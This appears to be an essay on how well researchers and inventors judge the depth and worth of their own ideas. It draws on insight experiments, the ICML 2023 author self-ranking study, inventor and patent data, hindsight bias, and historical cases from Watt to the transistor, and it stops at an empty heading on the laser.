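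Experimenters can also produce false Ahas deliberately. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (2022), Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues had 150 students read lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve anagrams. One anagram in each set was a trap. In this set, it looked like a scrambled "gardener", but its letters spelled "endanger". The students had an Aha for a wrong answer on 37% of the traps, compared with 7% to 9% of the other anagrams. In a second experiment with 150 people online, the rate was 24% when the trap followed a related list and looked like the expected word. It fell to 12% when the list was related but the letters were scrambled at random, and to 7% when the trap still looked like the wrong word but the list was unrelated.

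In *The illusion of insight* (Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues, 2023), a simple warning did not reduce false Ahas among 255 participants, and a detailed explanation of the trick reduced them only a little. Grimmer and colleagues conclude that the feeling depends on what people already believe or have in mind. A researcher who has spent years with one theory may be primed in a similar way to someone who has just read ten gardening words.

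An Aha can even affect beliefs about something else. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) gave people statements in which one word was an anagram, such as the false claim that the Cocos Islands belong to Indonesia. There were 26 statements, half of them false, and people had 20 seconds to unscramble each word (Warren, 2019, *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*). They rated a statement as truer when they had solved its anagram, and truer still when the solution came with an Aha, even though solving an anagram is not evidence that the statement is true.

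The same group repeated this in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) with claims that nobody can easily prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". Two samples of 1,500 people rated the claims on a 12-point scale, and ratings were about 0.8 to 0.9 points higher when people had an Aha. In a further experiment, some people solved the anagram first and saw the claim only after a ten-second delay. They gave it an average rating of 5.98, compared with 6.94 from people who saw the claim and the anagram together. People who judged the claim before doing any anagram gave it 5.97, so the delay removed the whole effect. But the people in the delay group never saw the claim during the Aha, so this doesn't show that the effect wears off after ten seconds.

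Makers often have an Aha while solving one part of a larger problem. The satisfaction of getting that part to work might make the general idea behind it seem truer or more important than it is.

### What mathematicians say about their own certainty

The puzzles in these experiments differ greatly from research problems. Someone already knows the answer, or at least what would count as one, and solvers need minutes at most. The experiments also compare the feeling of insight only with correctness, not with depth. A correctly solved rebus has little depth, and nobody builds on it.

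The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard collected accounts of real discoveries in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). The best-known is Henri Poincaré's, from a 1908 lecture to psychologists in Paris. Around 1880, Poincaré had been studying a new class of functions. As he stepped onto a bus in the town of Coutances, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define them were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt completely certain and checked the result only after he got home. The idea was correct, and it was deep because it connected two areas of mathematics that had seemed unrelated.

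But Poincaré warned about such certainty: "Often this feeling deceives us without being any the less vivid." He said we discover the mistake only when we try to write the proof. He noticed this especially with ideas that came to him in bed while half asleep. The experiments mostly support him. Aha feelings are weaker on average when the answer is wrong, but in the first anagram experiment by Grimmer and colleagues they averaged 5.8 on a ten-point scale for wrong answers and 6.1 for right ones. That difference is too small to help anyone judge a single idea.

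Poincaré also observed that when one of his sudden ideas turned out to be false, it would almost always have been elegant if it had been true. Perhaps the feeling depends on how well an idea would tie things together, and so is a better guide to depth than to correctness. It would then be useful to a maker who has already checked that the idea works. Puzzle experiments can't test this, because the puzzles' solutions hardly differ in depth.

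Hadamard's career offers examples on both sides. When he submitted his doctoral thesis in 1892, his examiner Charles Hermite said it would be useful to find applications, and Hadamard had none. Before the thesis defence he learned of a prize question from the French Academy of Sciences and found that his results answered it. He said only his feeling for the interest of the problem had guided him. But he admitted to missing two theorems that followed so directly from his work that other mathematicians later credited him with them. He published these stories some fifty years after the thesis, and his witnesses were mostly successful mathematicians, so his evidence also leaves out the failures.

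### When can researchers trust their intuition?

Daniel Kahneman documented errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and people must have been able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not. They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, which fits the results on false Ahas.

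Some research meets these conditions for judging whether an idea works. Someone who trains small neural networks can try a change and see its effect on the error within hours, hundreds of times a year. Mathematicians can write out their proofs, and software can now check many of them. People in both fields could learn which kinds of idea tend to succeed. Fields where one experiment takes five years offer much less practice.

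Researchers in every field get very little feedback on whether their ideas are significant, and they get it slowly. If 1% of improvements turn out to be insights, a researcher who makes five improvements a year for thirty years will make 150, and probably only one or two will be insights to learn from. The researcher will find out whether the last improvements were insights only after retiring. Researchers could also learn from other people's work, but they mostly hear about the ideas that succeeded.

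The feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting the people he picked out. Similarly, researchers who believe one of their ideas is deep will spend years extending it and persuade students to join them, which can make the idea more significant whether or not the first intuition was sound.

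Where it is easy to try an idea on a second problem, feedback on depth could come sooner, and researchers might develop a reliable sense of which tricks will carry over. That sense may not extend to long-term significance. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals often have real skill at some parts of their job and none at others, and find it hard to tell which are which. Someone who is usually right about which change will reduce the error tomorrow may feel equally sure about which one people will still be using in ten years.

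## How well do people rank their own ideas?

People feel an Aha as the answer comes to them, before anyone has checked it. Researchers also make slower judgements about work they have finished, and these are easier to test. Many researchers finish several papers at about the same time, so one can ask them which is best, record their answers, and later compare those answers with how each paper fared.

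### The ICML experiment

One large test of this kind took place at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers, and many submit several papers at once. On 26 January 2023, just after the deadline, Su, Zhang and colleagues emailed every author on the 6,538 submissions and asked those with more than one paper to rank their papers by quality (*Analysis of the ICML 2023 Ranking Data*, 2024). In response, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions. They knew their rankings would not affect which papers the conference accepted.

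In a self-ranking, an author orders several of their own works. This stops authors from giving every paper top marks, as they could if they rated each one out of ten, because they can only move one paper up by moving another down.

The team hoped to use such rankings to correct reviewers' scores using the Isotonic Mechanism, which Weijie Su proposed in 2021. If reviewers give an author's papers the average scores *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, the method finds the new scores *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ that minimize the sum of (*yᵢ* − *rᵢ*)² without contradicting the author's order. Suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third above the second. The method replaces 7 and 4 with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. The total is still 22, so authors can't use their rankings to raise all their scores. Su proved that authors do best by ranking their papers truthfully, under certain assumptions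 about what authors want.

To test whether the rankings were informative, the team picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score in this way, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the squared error by about 21%, so the authors' rankings helped predict other reviewers' scores. The difference in scores was small, though. Before the authors replied to the reviews, papers they ranked first averaged 4.80 out of 10, compared with 4.50 for papers they ranked last.

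In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) then counted citations from July 2023 to November 2024 for 1,527 of the papers. Authors' top-ranked papers received 19.99 citations on average, about twice as many as their lowest-ranked. The ratio was almost the same for accepted and rejected papers. The team also sorted each author's papers by reviewers' final scores.

| Papers | Sorted by | Average citations, highest | Average citations, lowest |
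|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted | Reviewers' scores | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected | Author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected | Reviewers' scores | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Among accepted papers, the authors' advantage over the reviewers depends on a single paper, the most cited in the data, with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers gave it a 5, lower than the scores they gave the authors' other submissions. The averages for accepted papers come from 280 authors, so this paper adds about 3.5 citations to an average each time it appears. Leaving it out once would reduce the gap for authors' rankings from 13.5 citations to about 10 and raise the gap for reviewers' scores from 7.9 to about 11. If insights are rare, spotting the one exceptional paper may be the skill that matters, but one success isn't enough to show that authors have it.

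The rejected papers are better evidence, because none had more than 253 citations, so no single paper could change the averages much. Among these papers, the authors' rankings separated the more cited from the less cited well, while the reviewers' scores hardly did. Su and colleagues suggest that reviewers may not bother to distinguish carefully between papers they don't want to accept.

The typical difference was small. The median accepted paper had 8 citations if its author ranked it first and 6 if its author ranked it last. For rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2. Most of the gap came from a minority of highly cited papers. About 17% of top-ranked papers had more than 35 citations, compared with 7% of the lowest-ranked.

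### How many hits would chance have found?

Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors. Chance could explain many of these first places, because many authors had only two or three papers to rank, and a paper counts if any one of its authors put it first. If two co-authors each ranked two papers by tossing a coin, a given paper would have a 75% chance of at least one first place.

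Comparing first places with last places is fairer. If the rankings were random, a paper would be as likely to come last as first, however long the lists are and however many co-authors took part. Of the 22 papers, 17 were ranked first by at least one author and 5 were ranked last by at least one, whereas chance would give about 11 of each. One paper came first on one author's list and last on another's, and one came neither first nor last, which leaves 16 with only first places and 4 with only last places. Tossing a coin 20 times gives 16 or more heads about 6 times in 1,000. This figure is approximate because some of the papers may share authors, but the authors probably ranked their papers better than chance.

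Reviewers did worse on the same 22 papers. Fourteen had the highest final score among an author's submissions and eight had the lowest. Chance would produce a split this favorable about one time in seven. The conference rejected seven of the 22, including four that had each been ranked first by at least one author.

### Did the authors make their favourites succeed?

Authors might cause the success they predict by posting a favourite paper online earlier, citing it in their own later work, and talking about it more. Su and colleagues checked for some of these effects. Top-ranked papers went online only four days earlier on average than the lowest-ranked ones, and the citation gap remained when they excluded authors' citations of their own work. The gap was already present in the first two months after the conference opened, when top-ranked papers averaged 1.62 citations, more than twice as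 many as the lowest-ranked. Papers that cite new work usually take months to appear, so publicity at the conference probably can't explain these early citations.

But authors can also promote a paper before a conference. More than a quarter of the submissions were online before the deadline, and more than half were online before authors saw their reviews. An author who had already given talks about one paper, or released better code for it, might well rank it first. The team also counted stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and mark projects they like. Accepted papers that their authors ranked first averaged 755 stars, compared with 347 for those ranked last, but promotion affects stars too.

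Some authors also knew how others had received their papers before ranking them. Su and colleagues note that the lowest-ranked papers were more likely to be resubmissions that another conference had rejected, so their authors may have been repeating what earlier reviewers told them. Other authors might have known that an early version was attracting attention online. A cleaner test would use only papers that nobody outside the team had read.

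Comparing each author's papers with one another controls for the author's fame and roughly for field, but it doesn't fully control for topic. In January 2023, someone with one paper on language models and another on a less popular subject could have guessed which would get more citations without knowing which was deeper.

The experiment by Su and colleagues supports the claim that authors can tell somewhat better than chance which of their papers other researchers will soon use. The researchers hypothesized that authors understand the "conceptual depth and long-term promise" of their work, but the results don't test depth because they cover only 16 months of citations. In that time, a useful dataset or a widely copied trick can collect hundreds of citations, while a general idea may need years before anyone finds a second use for it.

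### What happens when rankings have consequences?

The 2023 rankings are a good record of what authors believed, partly because the conference didn't use them in its decisions. Only 59.4% of the authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it did.

In *Rejoinder* (2026), Su, Zhang and colleagues answered comments on the experiment from several statisticians and computer scientists. Some critics expected authors to favour their first-author papers, or professors to favour the paper of a student about to look for a job. Yoshua Bengio and Dinghuai Zhang, and separately Sanmi Koyejo and Andreas Haupt, described how an author with one very strong paper and one borderline paper could rank the borderline paper first, because the strong one would get in anyway. In *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), Weichen Wang and Chengchun Shi point out that conferences take place every year, so authors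 can try different strategies and learn which ones work. They propose instead asking reviewers to rank the papers they read.

The method also helps people with many submissions most, since a longer list contains more information. Su and colleagues suggest dividing long lists into shorter ones by topic, which spreads the benefit more evenly and still reduces the squared error by about 21%. They agree that strategic ranking is a serious concern, so they prefer to use the adjusted scores mainly to decide which papers need a closer look, which an author has less to gain from influencing. ICML included adjusted scores in its real decisions for the first time in 2026, when it received 26,600 submissions. The team said in May that it expected to report results later that year.

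Bengio and Zhang also suggested asking authors to judge novelty, rigour and long-term impact separately. A single ranking by "quality" leaves each author to decide how much each of these counts. Separate judgements, made before any outcome is known, could show whether authors recognise depth better than they predict popularity.

### Authors' forecasts look much worse

A similar survey two years earlier had less flattering results. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked authors at NeurIPS 2021, another large machine-learning conference, how likely each of their papers was to be accepted. They told respondents that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions in the previous four years. The median answer was 70%, while the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

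Authors' low forecasts of acceptance were reasonably accurate. Above 35%, forecasts had no relation to whether the paper was accepted, so the conference accepted papers that their authors gave a 90% chance about as often as those given a 40% chance. More than one forecast in twenty was 100%.

Rastogi and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Lower scores are better. Senior researchers invited to oversee the conference's reviewers scored 0.33 on their own papers, and ordinary reviewers scored 0.36. Both groups would have done better by forecasting 25%, roughly the conference's usual acceptance rate, for every paper, which would have scored about 0.19.

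Only 27% of possible answers came in, and some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked. But the error was probably too large for these problems to explain all of it.

The same survey asked authors to rank their papers by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted paper higher 66% of the time. The result was very similar when Rastogi and colleagues ordered each author's papers by the forecast probabilities instead. So forecasts that were almost useless as probabilities still ordered the papers fairly well. If an author overestimates every paper's chances by forty points, each forecast will be badly wrong, but the error cancels out when we compare two of that author's papers.

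The 66% agreement doesn't measure exactly how good the authors' rankings were, because reviewers make mistakes too. Co-authors provide another check. Two people who had written the same two papers disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. If one paper really is better, and each author independently picks the wrong one with probability *e*, they disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this to 0.32 gives *e* = 0.2, so each author would be right 80% of the time. But co-authors probably share some errors, because they worked on the same projects and heard the same arguments for them, in which case they would be right less than 80% of the time.

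Rastogi and colleagues also considered the explanation that there may be no single true order. One author may care about a new theorem and another about a practical result. In the ICML data, co-authors disagreed on 31% of pairs when reviewers' average scores for the two papers were within one point of each other, and still disagreed on 26% when the scores were further apart. This suggests that some of the disagreement was about what makes a paper good.

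### Creators and their first ideas

People outside computer science also overrate their own work. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, studied 339 circus professionals, some who created acts and some who managed shows. The professionals watched videos of new acts and forecast how much the public would like them, share them and give money to the performers. More than 13,000 members of the public then watched the videos.

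Creators were better than managers at forecasting how other people's novel acts would do, but they had no such advantage with their own. According to Lee (2016), they overestimated how well their own videos would do with the audience. A lack of taste doesn't explain this, since they judged similar acts by other people fairly well. Creators who had succeeded in the past with poor ideas lost some of their advantage over managers, perhaps because undeserved success teaches people to look for the wrong things.

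*When silver is gold* (Berg, 2019) examines whether people can recognise their best idea while it is still rough, whereas the ICML authors and circus performers were judging finished work. In five experiments, people came up with several initial ideas for a creative task, such as a new piece of fitness equipment or a way to keep people awake in self-driving cars. They ranked the ideas by how creative each could become, and then developed one. Experts and consumers who had not taken part rated the results (Walsh, 2019).

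When people had little time to develop an idea, their first choice did best, as they had predicted. When they had more time, the idea they had ranked second tended to end up best. These second choices were more abstract than the first, and the value of an abstract idea is harder to see than that of a concrete one until someone has worked on it. People were better at picking the right idea if they first asked themselves why an idea was good instead of how.

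This matters for insights because a general idea is often abstract at first. The experiments suggest that people tend to underrate such an idea when they are deciding what to work on, even if they could rank it correctly once it was finished. The effect was not large, since the best idea was usually near the top of the list. The experiments also dealt with small products developed quickly, and raters judged creativity without waiting to see what anyone built on the ideas. On longer lists of ten or twenty ideas, Berg thought the best one would probably be in the top half, below the favourite but not necessarily second.

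### Inventors who heard that they should stop

Researchers whose machine-learning paper fails lose little besides time, but independent inventors often spend their own savings. In Canada, many inventors paid the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo to evaluate their ideas, usually before they reached the market. The Centre evaluated more than 13,000 projects between 1976 and 2000. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) describes the process. An inventor filled in a questionnaire and paid about US$185 (in 1995), and an expert rated the idea on 37 criteria and gave an overall recommendation. By then, inventors had spent an average of about C$6,600 on developing their ideas.

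In *The return to independent invention*, Åstebro (2003) examined 1,091 of these inventions and found that only 7% to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, but six had returns above 1,400%. The average return on the whole group was 11.4%, less than the long-run return on funds that back young companies.

Åstebro and Koehler compared the experts' forecasts with what happened to 559 ideas and found that the experts had ranked the ideas in roughly the right order. An abstract that Decision Science News reprinted suggests that this took little intuition. Åstebro and Samir Elhedhli could reproduce 91.8% of the experts' correct forecasts by adding up an idea's good and bad ratings separately. The inventors could have listed similar ratings themselves.

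Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza surveyed the inventors for *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*. Of those whom the experts advised to stop, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after this advice. Past spending also mattered, and someone who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference, although inventors were more overconfident than the general population. Adomdza's *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* found that inventors who had worked on an invention for longer gave less weight to the experts' advice.

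Continuing after a bad rating can be reasonable. Six of the 75 inventions that reached the market earned enormous returns, and some inventors may understand the odds and enjoy the gamble, as lottery players do. But money already spent on an invention isn't evidence that it will sell. Since past spending and optimism both made people continue, many of them probably did so for those reasons, and not because they knew something about the invention that the expert didn't.

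### How long do patent owners take to learn?

Patent owners reveal what they think of their inventions when they decide whether to renew their patents. Many countries charge a yearly fee to keep a patent in force, and an owner who stops paying loses the patent. In *Patents as Options*, Pakes (1986) used renewals in France, Britain and Germany after the Second World War to estimate how uncertain owners were about the value of their patents and how quickly they learned about it.

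The owner's decision works like this. Let *r* be what the patent earns this year, *c* this year's fee and *β* slightly less than 1, to allow for the fact that money next year is worth less than money now. The value of holding the patent at age *t* is

*V*ₜ(*r*) = max{0, *r* − *c* + *β* E[*V*ₜ₊₁]}

where E[*V*ₜ₊₁] is the value the owner expects it to have next year. The owner pays if the second expression is above zero. Suppose the fee is $100 and the patent earns nothing, but there is a 5% chance that the owner will find a use for it worth $5,000. That chance is worth about $250, so it makes sense to pay. If the owner has found no use after a few years and the chance has fallen to 1%, it is worth only $50, and the owner should let the patent go.

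An owner may renew a patent because they are still finding out whether it is valuable, rather than because they already think it is. The pattern of renewals at different ages and fees shows how long owners expect to keep learning about a patent's value. Pakes found that people apply for patents when they are still very unsure what the patents are worth, and do most of their learning within about five years. Most patents turn out to be worth little, and a few valuable ones pay for the rest.

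These estimates assume that owners understand their chances and act on them sensibly, which the Canadian inventors did not always do. The data look the same whether an owner keeps paying out of optimism or because they realistically still have something to learn. The owner is often a company rather than the person who had the idea. Pakes and Simpson (1989) also distinguish the value of patent protection from the value of the patented idea. If competitors can easily find another way to do the same thing, a patent may be worthless even though the idea behind it is excellent. Renewals are mostly evidence about how long it takes to learn a patent's commercial value, and learning what an idea is worth to everyone else could take much longer.

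### Order is easier than absolute worth

People seem to be better at ranking their own works than at judging how good any one of them is. They also have a fair sense of how uncertain their ranking is. In the ICML survey, authors estimated the probability that reviewers would score their lowest-ranked paper at least as high as their highest-ranked one. The average estimate was 36.6%, and this happened to 42.2% of them. That error is much smaller than the error in forecasting a 70% chance of acceptance at a conference that accepts about 26% of papers.

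Berg's circus performers suggest that pride explains part of the difference, but the Canadian experts made a similar mistake about inventions that weren't theirs. Åstebro and Koehler found that the experts ordered the ideas well but overestimated their chance of success and gave forecasts that were too extreme. They think this happened because the experts concentrated on the details of each invention and neglected the base rate, which is how often inventions of this kind succeed. Someone can compare two ideas using their details, but to judge whether either will succeed, they also need to know how often similar ideas have failed.

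Åstebro and Koehler recommend ranking projects first and then looking up how often projects with that rank have succeeded. Authors could do the same with their papers. In the ICML data, only about 4% of papers that an author ranked first had more than 100 citations by November 2024, roughly three times the share for papers ranked last. The rankings were therefore informative, but an author who expected every favourite to be a major success would almost always have been wrong.

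## What did inventors say about their inventions at the time?

Su and colleagues followed the papers in their study for only sixteen months, which is too short to show whether makers can see what their work will be worth over decades. Older inventions can be judged over that span, but much of what we know about them comes from memoirs, speeches and interviews dating from after the inventors became famous. Even an honest inventor can misremember what he expected, because knowing the outcome changes what people think they knew beforehand.

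### Why memoirs are poor evidence

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in 1975 and described the experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account, while others also read a sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the real one, whether or not it was. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome from the facts in the account.

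In Fischhoff's experiment, students who weren't told who won gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who weren't told. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, people rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Measured in odds, the effect was strongest for outcomes that had looked unlikely beforehand, as great inventions often did.

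Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. He asked another 94 students to guess how people who hadn't known the outcome had answered. The students who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point scale, students who read of a British victory gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" a 5.78, while those who read of a Gurkha victory gave it a 4.11. A historian who searches an inventor's notebook for early signs of a breakthrough could easily give those signs too much weight in the same way.

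Fischhoff and Beyth studied a situation closer to writing a memoir. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

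Knowing a scientific result has a similar effect. In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff described experiments to people and told only some of them the results. People who knew a result found it less surprising, and thought it more likely to happen again, than people who considered it as a possibility, according to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023). The difference shrank but did not disappear when people had to explain how the experiment could have gone the other way.

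Attempts to repeat these studies have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a replication database, lists one success and two failures for the 1975 paper. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, testing 890 people and finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated one of the 1977 experiments with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. An effect of 0.40 means the average person who knows the result rates it as more predictable than about 66% of those who don't. Munnich and colleagues found little bias in 112 online workers and 166 students, but they had asked everyone to explain an alternative result before rating, which may have removed the bias.

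A ten-point shift would not make an inventor who expected nothing remember being certain. But inventors have other reasons to misremember, including patent disputes in which early understanding is worth money. Under patent law, an invention must not have been obvious before anyone had made it, and Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, found that hindsight distorted judgments of obviousness more than people had anticipated. Warning jurors about the bias did not solve the problem.

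Letters and notebooks from the time avoid this problem, although they can be wrong in other ways. Patents and press releases are dated too, but lawyers try to claim as many uses as they can and companies want publicity. The six cases below use records made at the time where possible. They bear on a pattern suggested by the examples in the economist Nathan Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, which describes one inventor after another who made something work but had little idea what it would be for.

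### Watt's separate condenser

James Watt made instruments for the University of Glasgow, and in the winter of 1763–64 he repaired its model of a Newcomen engine. In this engine, steam fills a cylinder, a jet of cold water condenses it, and air pressure pushes the piston down into the vacuum. The water also cools the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam condenses on the cold walls before doing any work. Watt's remedy was a second vessel, connected to the cylinder but kept cold, with a pump to keep it empty. Steam rushes into the second vessel and condenses there, while the cylinder stays hot.

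In the well-known story, the idea came to Watt on a Sunday walk across Glasgow Green, and he had the whole arrangement in his head before he passed the golf house. Watt told this story to Robert Hart almost fifty years after the walk, and Hart published it decades later.

On 29 April 1765 Watt wrote to his friend James Lind, "I can think of nothing else but this machine." He may have been just as excited about an improvement that was earlier and smaller than the separate condenser. Biographers often quote the letter as proof that he knew the condenser's importance, but they usually date the walk on which he thought of it to May, after he wrote the letter. Watt also expected only a modest gain, raising water 44 feet with the steam that an ordinary engine needed for 32, and he looked forward to making a very thin cylinder. His later engines burned about a third as much coal as an ordinary Newcomen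 engine.

Watt's patent of January 1769 is better evidence that he understood the principle. In it, he starts from the rule that the cylinder must stay as hot as the steam entering it for as long as the engine runs, and derives the separate condenser from that. The patent's title mentions only saving steam and fuel in "fire engines", which were mostly pumps, but one clause describes ring-shaped steam vessels for turning a shaft. Watt was already thinking about other uses, so Rosenberg's claim that people long regarded the steam engine exclusively as a pump is true of most buyers but not of him.

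The manufacturer Matthew Boulton saw early that there was a large market for Watt's engines. In February 1769 he turned down a licence to build them in three English counties, writing that it would be worth his while to make them "for all the world". By June 1781 he was urging Watt to build engines for mills, because there was no other region like Cornwall, full of flooded mines. Boulton and Watt had built nearly 500 engines by 1800, and about 300 of them turned machinery. They had needed John Wilkinson's new boring machine to make cylinders accurate enough to hold the steam. Watt distrusted the high-pressure steam that later drove locomotives.

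### The Wright brothers on control and wing data

Wilbur Wright's letters show his confidence changing from year to year. In May 1899 he asked the Smithsonian Institution for its publications on flight and hoped to "add my mite" to help whoever eventually succeeded. In September 1900 he told his father that there was a "slight possibility" of fame and fortune in flying. On 2 October 1902, fourteen months before the Wrights flew with an engine, he wrote to his father from their camp at Kitty Hawk that the flying problem was "nearing its solution".

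The Wrights' main idea was about balance. Otto Lilienthal, the best-known glider pilot of the 1890s, steered by swinging his body and died in a crash in 1896. In 1899 the Wrights tested a kite whose wings they could twist with cords to make one side lift more than the other. Wilbur described this method to the engineer Octave Chanute in May 1900, and said that flight chiefly needed "skill rather than machinery". The wing that produced more lift also produced more drag and pulled the glider round, so in 1902 the brothers added a movable rudder, which let the pilot control all three kinds of rotation.

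Their second advance was better data. Engineers calculated lift from the formula

*L* = *k* *S* *V*² *C*

where *S* is the wing area, *V* the speed, *C* a number from a table that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* a constant for the pressure of moving air. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They worked out from their own measurements that *k* was about 0.0033 and not the accepted 0.005, so the accepted value alone overstated lift by half. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and compared as many as 200 wing shapes.

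Wilbur Wright's most famous forecast comes from his later recollection. In a speech in Paris in 1908, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. In another account, his words were "not within our lifetime". Hindsight seems to have done little in this case to make success look inevitable, perhaps because early despair makes a better story.

The Wright brothers applied for a patent in March 1903, nine months before the first powered flight. The application describes a glider, and its claims cover the control system but not an engine. Octave Chanute recognised the value of their work and had invited Wilbur to lecture to engineers in Chicago in 1901.

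In January 1905 the Wright brothers offered their machine to the US government for "scouting and carrying messages in time of war". The War Department replied as if the brothers had asked for money to develop an unproven idea. Armies used aeroplanes mainly for scouting when war began in 1914, so the brothers were right about the first important use. If Orville's recollection in a 1917 letter is accurate, they also wrongly expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible.

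### Szilard's chain reaction

In September 1933 *The Times* reported a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone looking for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, because physicists were firing protons at atoms and hitting a nucleus so rarely that the beam used far more energy than the hits released.

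Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, thought of a process that would need no beam. If a neutron breaks up a nucleus and frees two more neutrons, those two can free four, and the four can free eight. After 80 doublings there are about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. By his own account, given many years later, he had the idea while crossing a London street soon after reading about Rutherford's speech.

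The earliest surviving record is from March 1934, when Szilard sent Hugo Hirst, founder of Britain's General Electric Company, some pages from an H. G. Wells novel about atomic power. "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, but he suspected that the novelists' forecasts would prove more accurate than the scientists'. In June he applied for a patent in which he described the chain reaction and explained that a large enough mass of the right material would explode. The War Office saw no need to keep it secret, but the Admiralty agreed to do so in 1936.

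Szilard did not know which element would work. He first hoped it would be beryllium and later indium, and was wrong both times. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent. The next day, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann submitted the paper that led to the discovery of fission in uranium. When the news reached Szilard in January, he wrote to the financier Lewis Strauss that it revived hopes and fears he had "as good as abandoned", and he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his request. By March he and Walter Zinn had found at Columbia University that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. The reactor that Fermi's team started in 1942 relied on these neutrons.

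Szilard recognised the principle of the nuclear chain reaction and its two main uses before anyone knew of a material that would work. But in December 1938 he would have said that the idea had failed.

### The transistor

Telephone companies used vacuum tubes to amplify speech, but tubes were bulky, ran hot and burned out. On 16 December 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Telephone Laboratories pressed two gold contacts, a few hundredths of a millimetre apart, onto a piece of germanium. A small signal at one contact controlled a larger current at the other. A week later they used the device to amplify speech for their managers, and on 24 December Brattain wrote in his notebook that "a distinct gain in speech level could be heard" when they switched the device into the circuit.

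The notebook entry describes a result and makes no forecast. Brattain later recalled telling his carpool that he had just done the most important experiment of his life. In its press release of 30 June 1948, the best early record of its view, Bell Labs said the transistor worked on "an entirely new physical principle" and might have "far-reaching significance" in electronics and communication. Bardeen and Brattain's explanation was incomplete. They thought the current flowed mainly along the surface of the germanium, until their colleague John Shive showed in February 1948 that it could flow through the interior. William Shockley, who led their group, had already designed a different transistor that depended on current flowing through the interior.

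*The New York Times* reported the transistor in a small item in its radio column on 1 July 1948, after Bell Labs had kept the device secret for six months. The item said that the transistor could replace vacuum tubes, and described demonstrations in a radio, a telephone system and a television set. Rosenberg uses this coverage as an example of blindness to the invention's potential. He wrongly dates the item to December 1947 and writes that it suggested no use except hearing aids, which makes people at the time look more short-sighted than they were.

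Transistors first sold in large numbers in hearing aids and portable radios, and later took over computing. Shockley expected transistors to be used in computers before there was a product, and in a 1949 radio interview he called the transistor the "ideal nerve cell" for electronic brains. Nobody at Bell Labs seems to have written in 1948 that engineers would put billions of transistors on a chip.

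### The laser

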